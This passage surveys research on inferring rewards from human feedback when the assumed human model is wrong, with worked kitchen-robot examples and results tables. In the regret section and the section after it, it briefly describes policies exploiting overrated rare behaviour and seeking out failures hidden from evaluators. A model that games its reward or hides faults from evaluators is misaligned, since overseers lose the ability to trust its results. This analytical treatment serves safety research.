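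Success across many games would be a good reason to try the model at home. Using it there would still assume that the owner judges her own kitchen the way players judge a game with fixed prices. Shah and colleagues consider even their milder version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Directly testing the assumption about the owner would require knowing her reward function for the kitchen.

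## What a wrong human model costs

A designer can neither confirm a human model nor learn one from behaviour alone, so the model will contain some error. How much the error matters depends on the robot's task. Large errors can be harmless if the robot only has to repeat its owner's best habits in the kitchen where she taught it, but even small ones can reverse its behaviour when it has to weigh second-best options or work somewhere new.

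### Which errors leave the best policy intact

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from demonstrations. The learner assumes a model f, which turns each reward function into a policy, while the person really follows another model, g. The learner sees her policy and picks a reward function that would have produced it under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g under four conditions:

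1. Every reward function the learner could pick is equivalent to the true one.
2. g never produces a policy that f rules out.
3. The learner would also find an equivalent reward function if f were correct.
4. f and g differ.

The first condition contains the main idea, and the others exclude cases where the question is undefined or trivial. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weak sense if they have the same best policies, and in the strong sense if they put all policies in the same order. The strong sense matters when the robot can't carry out the best policy.

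Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors three common models tolerate. The first assumes that the person's demonstrations are optimal. The second, the Boltzmann model, assumes that she chooses noisily at each step. The third, the maximum-entropy model, assumes that she maximises her return plus α times the entropy of her choices, a measure of how evenly she spreads them.

| Assumed model | Best policies still right if | Order of all policies still right if |
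|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the model is exactly right | almost never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | (no simple description) | only α is wrong |

The optimal model assumes that people never make mistakes. If an owner leaves one cup in five on the table by mistake, a learner using this model must infer that she likes the table as much as the shelf.

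The Boltzmann model is much more robust in the weak sense. The owner's mistakes can follow any pattern, provided that the best action remains the most common one in every state. Robustness in the strong sense requires her choices to follow the exact exponential curve. Suppose a cup is worth 3 on the shelf, 1 on the table and −5 on the floor, and the owner uses the shelf 80% of the time and each of the other places 10%. The learner correctly ranks the shelf first, but it rates the table and the floor as equal. When the shelf is full, the robot has no reason to choose the table over the floor.

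Even the weak guarantee fails for some sensible people. Suppose a cup is worth 1 in the only slot on the rack and 0.8 in any of four spots on the counter. A maximum-entropy owner with α = 1 also values the freedom to vary her choice, so the counter is worth 0.8 + log 4 ≈ 2.19 to her and the rack only 1. She uses the counter 77% of the time, and a Boltzmann learner infers that the counter is better.

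### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

These results assume that the learner knows how the owner discounts the future and how likely each action is to succeed. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee a reward function with the right best policies. The discounting result excludes environments where actions have no effect. They also measure the error as a distance from 0 to 1, with opposite reward functions 1 apart. An arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics rules out any guarantee better than 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

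Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. The learner could add 450 for picking up a cup, −50 for each step of holding it and −500 for putting it down to any reward function it finds, without changing the fit. At a discount factor of 0.90, picking up a cup and putting it down at the next step adds 450 − 0.90 × 500 = 0. At 0.91, it adds 450 − 455 = −5. If a shelved cup is worth 1, a robot that plans with this altered reward function and the owner's true discount factor will leave every cup on the table.

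A robot that plans with the learner's mistaken factor of 0.90 would behave well in the same kitchen, because the error in the reward function cancels the error in the factor. Under the Boltzmann model, the fitted reward function makes the owner's most frequent actions optimal at that factor. Problems arise when somebody reuses the reward function with another factor or in another place.

Errors about dynamics are harder to cancel, because a robot that trains in the real kitchen is subject to the real dynamics. Suppose 79% of cups arrive safely, but the learner assumes 80%. If the owner values a safe cup at 1 and a spill at −3, carrying the last cup is worth 0.16 to her. Rewards of 25 for a safe cup and −99.2 for a spill also give 0.16 at the assumed 80%, so they fit her choices. At the true 79%, those rewards make carrying worth −1.08, so a robot trained on them docks without the cup.

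Both examples use implausibly large rewards, and a learner that favoured small rewards would avoid these failures. The theorems cover the worst case over all reward functions, so they show that the three models don't rule out such failures, but not how often they occur.

The same caution applies to a result about small errors in observed behaviour. An owner with β = 1 shelves a cup 50.25% of the time if she values a shelved cup at 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if she values it at −0.01. The two policies are nearly identical, but the reward functions are opposites. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this problem. They add that their proof establishes it only for reward functions very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. Their measure of distance between reward functions also ignores scale, so it counts this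 case as a complete reversal even though the owner loses only 0.01 per cup.

### When a small model error means a small reward error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they too begin with a negative result. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

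In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). Her true θ is almost 0, but in a tiny interval next to 1 she is a billion times more likely to choose each number than the learner's model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it about once in 1,700 tries, and the KL divergence between her behavior and the model is only about 0.01. But if the learner's whole dataset is one choice from that interval, the learner infers that θ is close to 1.

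Hong and colleagues generalise this to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset. In every case, a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still make the learner's squared error more than half the largest possible. They require each recorded action to be the person's single most likely one, but with continuous actions this means only that the probability density is highest there. In the example, the peak is so narrow that the person almost never chooses an action within it.

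Their positive result needs two premises. The true parameters must be the only ones that best explain the data under the correct human model. The log-probability of every action, in both the real and the assumed model, must also curve downwards as the parameters change, by at least some amount c. They call this strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as θ rises must not become popular again later. Then, averaged over the datasets the person might produce,

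squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The bound depends on the curvature of the loss. With unlimited data, the KL divergence limits how much worse the true θ can fit than the learner's best θ. If the loss rises steeply away from its minimum, a θ that fits almost as well as the best one must be close to it.

Suppose an owner shelves a cup with probability σ(1.2θ), the learner assumes σ(θ), and the true θ is 1. The learner then infers that θ is 1.2. The KL divergence is 0.0037, and if θ must lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. The error bound is then 0.26, and the actual error is 0.2. If θ could lie between −6 and 6, c would drop to about 0.001 and the bound would rise to 2.6. The curve is nearly flat for an owner who almost always does the same thing, so the learner can infer little from her behaviour about how strong her preference is.

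The positive and negative results are compatible because the positive result averages over datasets, while the negative result lets an adversary choose the person's behaviour to fit a dataset that already exists. If the person with the quirk made a thousand choices, probably at most one would come from the odd interval, and the learner would no longer estimate that θ is near 1. Her behaviour also violates the log-concavity condition, because the quirk appears suddenly when θ falls below 0.001.

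Log-concavity can also fail without an adversary. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a person who often moves up could have either a low or a high θ.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, which makes their bound harder to reconcile with the theorems of Skalse and Abate. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume a unique true reward. This assumption excludes the alternative reward functions created by shaping and redistribution, which the theorems of Skalse and Abate rely on. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely determine a single reward function, that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. For example, rewards of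 0.01 and −0.01 are close but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour.

The bounds can also be too loose to be reassuring. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, Hong and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 8.9 on the KL divergence, over two thousand times the divergence in the cup example.

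Their experiments were more encouraging than that number. On three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future, and the learner had to infer the value of reaching a goal. In a spacecraft landing game, it had to infer the landing pad's position. In every setting, the reward error was smaller when the divergence was smaller. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the spacecraft game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. They then trained a network to imitate these players. As they blended more of this network into the learner's model, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately.

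In each of these tests, the learner chose one number from 32 or 64 candidates. So few candidates leave little room for the ambiguities that concern Skalse and Abate. The improvement with real people also came from moving a wrong model toward the right one, along a path that a designer could follow only if they already had an accurate imitation of the person.

### Mistaking the options or the intention

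A robot can be wrong about which options a person had to choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, classifies the ways the robot's list of options can differ from the real one. Some kinds of mismatch make no difference on average, while others lead the robot to infer the opposite of what it should.

Suppose an owner carries a cup across one metre of carpet. The learner's model says she could have avoided the carpet by taking one second longer through the hall. It initially gives equal probability to a relaxed owner, who loses 0.5 per metre of carpet, and a strict owner, who loses 3. With β = 2, the learner assigns 98% probability to the relaxed owner after observing her walk. But the hall door was locked, and the only other route took the same time and crossed three metres of carpet. With the correct options, the learner would assign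 53% probability to the strict owner.

Including an option the human didn't have misleads the learner only if some plausible reward function makes that option attractive. If the learner had wrongly included a detour through the garden that takes a minute longer, its conclusion would hardly change. A designer who can't list the options exactly should therefore worry most about getting the attractive ones right.

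The learner can also be wrong about why the person acted. An owner who is teaching may walk in a wide circle round the carpet to make her point, when she would normally cut the corner. Milli and Dragan, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), ask whether a robot should assume that people teach in this way. A literal person does what is best in itself, and a literal robot interprets her accordingly. A teaching person chooses whatever will lead a literal robot to behave best, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is doing so. If V(person, robot) is the expected return for each pairing, then

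V(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ V(teaching, literal) ≥ V(literal, literal) ≥ V(literal, pedagogic).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher, the second because the teacher responds as well as possible to a literal robot, and the third because the literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person. Treating a teacher as literal therefore lowers the pair's performance, but they still do at least as well as if she had not been teaching. There is no such guarantee when the robot treats a literal person as a teacher. A pedagogic robot that sees a hurried owner cut the corner may assume that anyone who minded the carpet would have conspicuously avoided it.

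This makes the literal assumption safer, provided that the teacher and the robot respond to each other exactly as the theory says. But real teachers may misjudge how a robot learns. Milli and Dragan also tested both assumptions on human data, and the results supported their conclusion that the pedagogic assumption is fragile.

### Too much trust in one kind of feedback

Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β only rescales the learned reward if all the feedback comes from one source, but with several sources it changes how much weight the learner gives each of them.

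Suppose the owner from the carpet example is strict and the route through the hall is open this time. During a demonstration, she absent-mindedly crosses the carpet once. Later she compares clips of the same two routes and prefers the one through the hall. With β = 1, each such comparison favours the hypothesis that she is strict by 2.3 to 1. How strongly the slip counts against that hypothesis depends on the β the learner assumes for demonstrations.

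| Assumed β | Odds the slip gives to the relaxed owner | Comparisons needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 41 to 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 480 million to 1 | 24 |

Setting β too low wastes information, which more feedback can make up for, but setting it too high means a single mistake can outweigh a lot of good evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports the same asymmetry in simulations and a user study. Overestimating people's rationality made the learned rewards much worse, while fitting β to data for each type of feedback improved them, even when people had systematic biases. Comparisons can also be more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, so the usual advice to start with demonstrations depends on how well the demonstrator acts.

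In 2026, Baur and colleagues tested larger errors with MAVRL, their method for learning from four types of feedback. They simulated almost random comparisons, with β = 0.01, while the learner's model used β = 5. When two clips differed by 1 in average reward per step, the simulated evaluator picked the better one 50.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% under the learner's model. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed β was 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the evaluator much slower to press the stop button than the learner's model assumed.

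The table gives the scores of the resulting policies on three grids, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With all four types intact, the joint method scored 100, 100 and 95.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff, alone | Cliff, with the other three | Sparse, alone | Sparse, with the other three | Trap, alone | Trap, with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
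| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 90 | 80 → 20 | 90 | 78 → 43 | 92 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 38 | 95 → 10 | 50 | 47 → 43 | 73 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 | 60 → 36 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 | 90 → 20 | 90 | 46 → 46 | 100 |
| All four | – | 43 | – | 50 | – | 54 |

Sound feedback compensated well for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. The grids used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops but only one demonstration, so one misread trajectory lost the robot up to 62 points. The high assumed β probably explains this loss, as it does for the absent-minded owner. Each average comes from ten runs, with a standard error of up to 17 points, so the smaller differences may be chance. The corrupted answers were also close to random. A consistent bias that pushed several types of feedback in the same wrong direction would be harder to correct with sound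 feedback.

An alternative to joint inference is to train a separate reward model on each type of feedback and then combine the models. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments and found that types other than comparisons can also produce strong reward models. When Baur and colleagues averaged separately trained models, the policies scored 55 on the cliff grid and 47 on the trap grid, far below joint inference. Such models can differ in scale and shaping, so their average may represent none of them well. Neither study used human feedback, so neither shows how well the methods would handle the errors people really make.

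### From reward error to regret

A designer cannot predict how a robot will behave from the reward error alone, even if that error is measured accurately. On the cliff grid, Baur and colleagues measured how far each learned reward function was from the true one, using a distance that ignores shaping and scale. The reward function learned from comparisons alone had a distance of 0.614, and its policy scored 59. The one learned from one pair of feedback types was slightly further from the truth, at 0.626, but its policy scored 99.

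Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, explain how a reward function can look accurate and still lead to a bad policy. A policy's regret is how far its true return falls short of the best policy's. They prove that a sufficiently low average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward function within that error leads to a policy with high regret. This happens because training the policy changes which behaviours occur.

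Suppose that before training, the robot shelves the evening's cups 60% of the time, leaves them on the table 39.9% of the time, and stacks them into a tall tower 0.1% of the time.

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True return | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve the cups | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Leave them on the table | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Build a tower | 0.1% | −10 | 5 |

The fitted return is exactly right in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the average error is 0.001 × 15 = 0.015. Towers appear in only about one random comparison out of 500, so the mistake would hardly affect measured accuracy. But a robot that maximises the fitted return builds a tower every evening, with a regret of 11.

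An average error below 0.011 would have prevented this, because the tower can overtake the shelf only if its return is overrated by at least 11, which adds at least 0.011 to the average error. If towers made up one clip in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.000011. A designer who doesn't know how rare the dangerous behaviours are therefore can't tell whether the measured error is low enough.

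The usual penalty for moving a language model away from its starting point limits this problem. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, the probability of each behaviour under the best policy is proportional to its starting probability times exp(fitted return / λ).

| λ | Share of towers | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 82% | −8.04 |

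A strong penalty allows a small improvement, and a weaker one makes the robot perform worse than it did before training. Fluri and colleagues prove that, even with such penalties, a reward function with low error can still lead to high regret. The right penalty strength, λ, depends on how badly the reward function overrates rare behaviour, which the designer doesn't know.

A wrong human model can lead the learner to a bad policy. The size of the error matters less than whether it makes a bad behaviour look better than the good ones. If the learner assumes that the person giving feedback sees everything, it overrates failures hidden from that person, and the policy then seeks them out. But a learner that mistakes advantages for rewards still finds the best policy, even though it gets nearly every reward value wrong.

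### What the record of simple models tests

Developers can reply that the plain noisy-choice model's errors can't be very serious, because they have used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip and to make chatbots more useful. Part of the theory supports them. If the best action is usually the most common one, learning with the Boltzmann model produces the right policy for the environment where the demonstrations were given, however strange the person's mistakes are.

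Collecting comparisons while the robot trains, as Christiano and colleagues did, also corrects some errors. In the cup example, the owner would soon see many towers and vote against them, and the reward function would improve where it was wrong. This works only if she can recognise the fault. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often couldn't, so their verdicts alone would have made the training look successful.

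The record is therefore good evidence that the whole procedure, with fresh labels, tuned penalties and people watching, works on tasks where people can judge the result, but it is weaker evidence for the human model the procedure uses. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, both human models led to good driving once there were enough comparisons, so good driving would not have shown which model was wrong. A designer who sees bad behaviour also collects more labels or stops training earlier, and the finished system then counts as a success for the simple model.

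A more demanding test is to keep the learned reward function, change the environment and train a new policy. Baur and colleagues did this after learning from uncorrupted feedback. As they made the robot's actions on two grids more random, policies trained on rewards from all four types of feedback lost performance more slowly than those trained on rewards from a single type or by imitation. In the spacecraft game, they strengthened gravity and added wind. Imitation failed badly, while policies trained on rewards learned from demonstrations or from all four types performed much better. These runs changed the environment but kept the human model correct, so they did not test the combination of a new environment and a wrong human model that a robot would face when moved to a new home.
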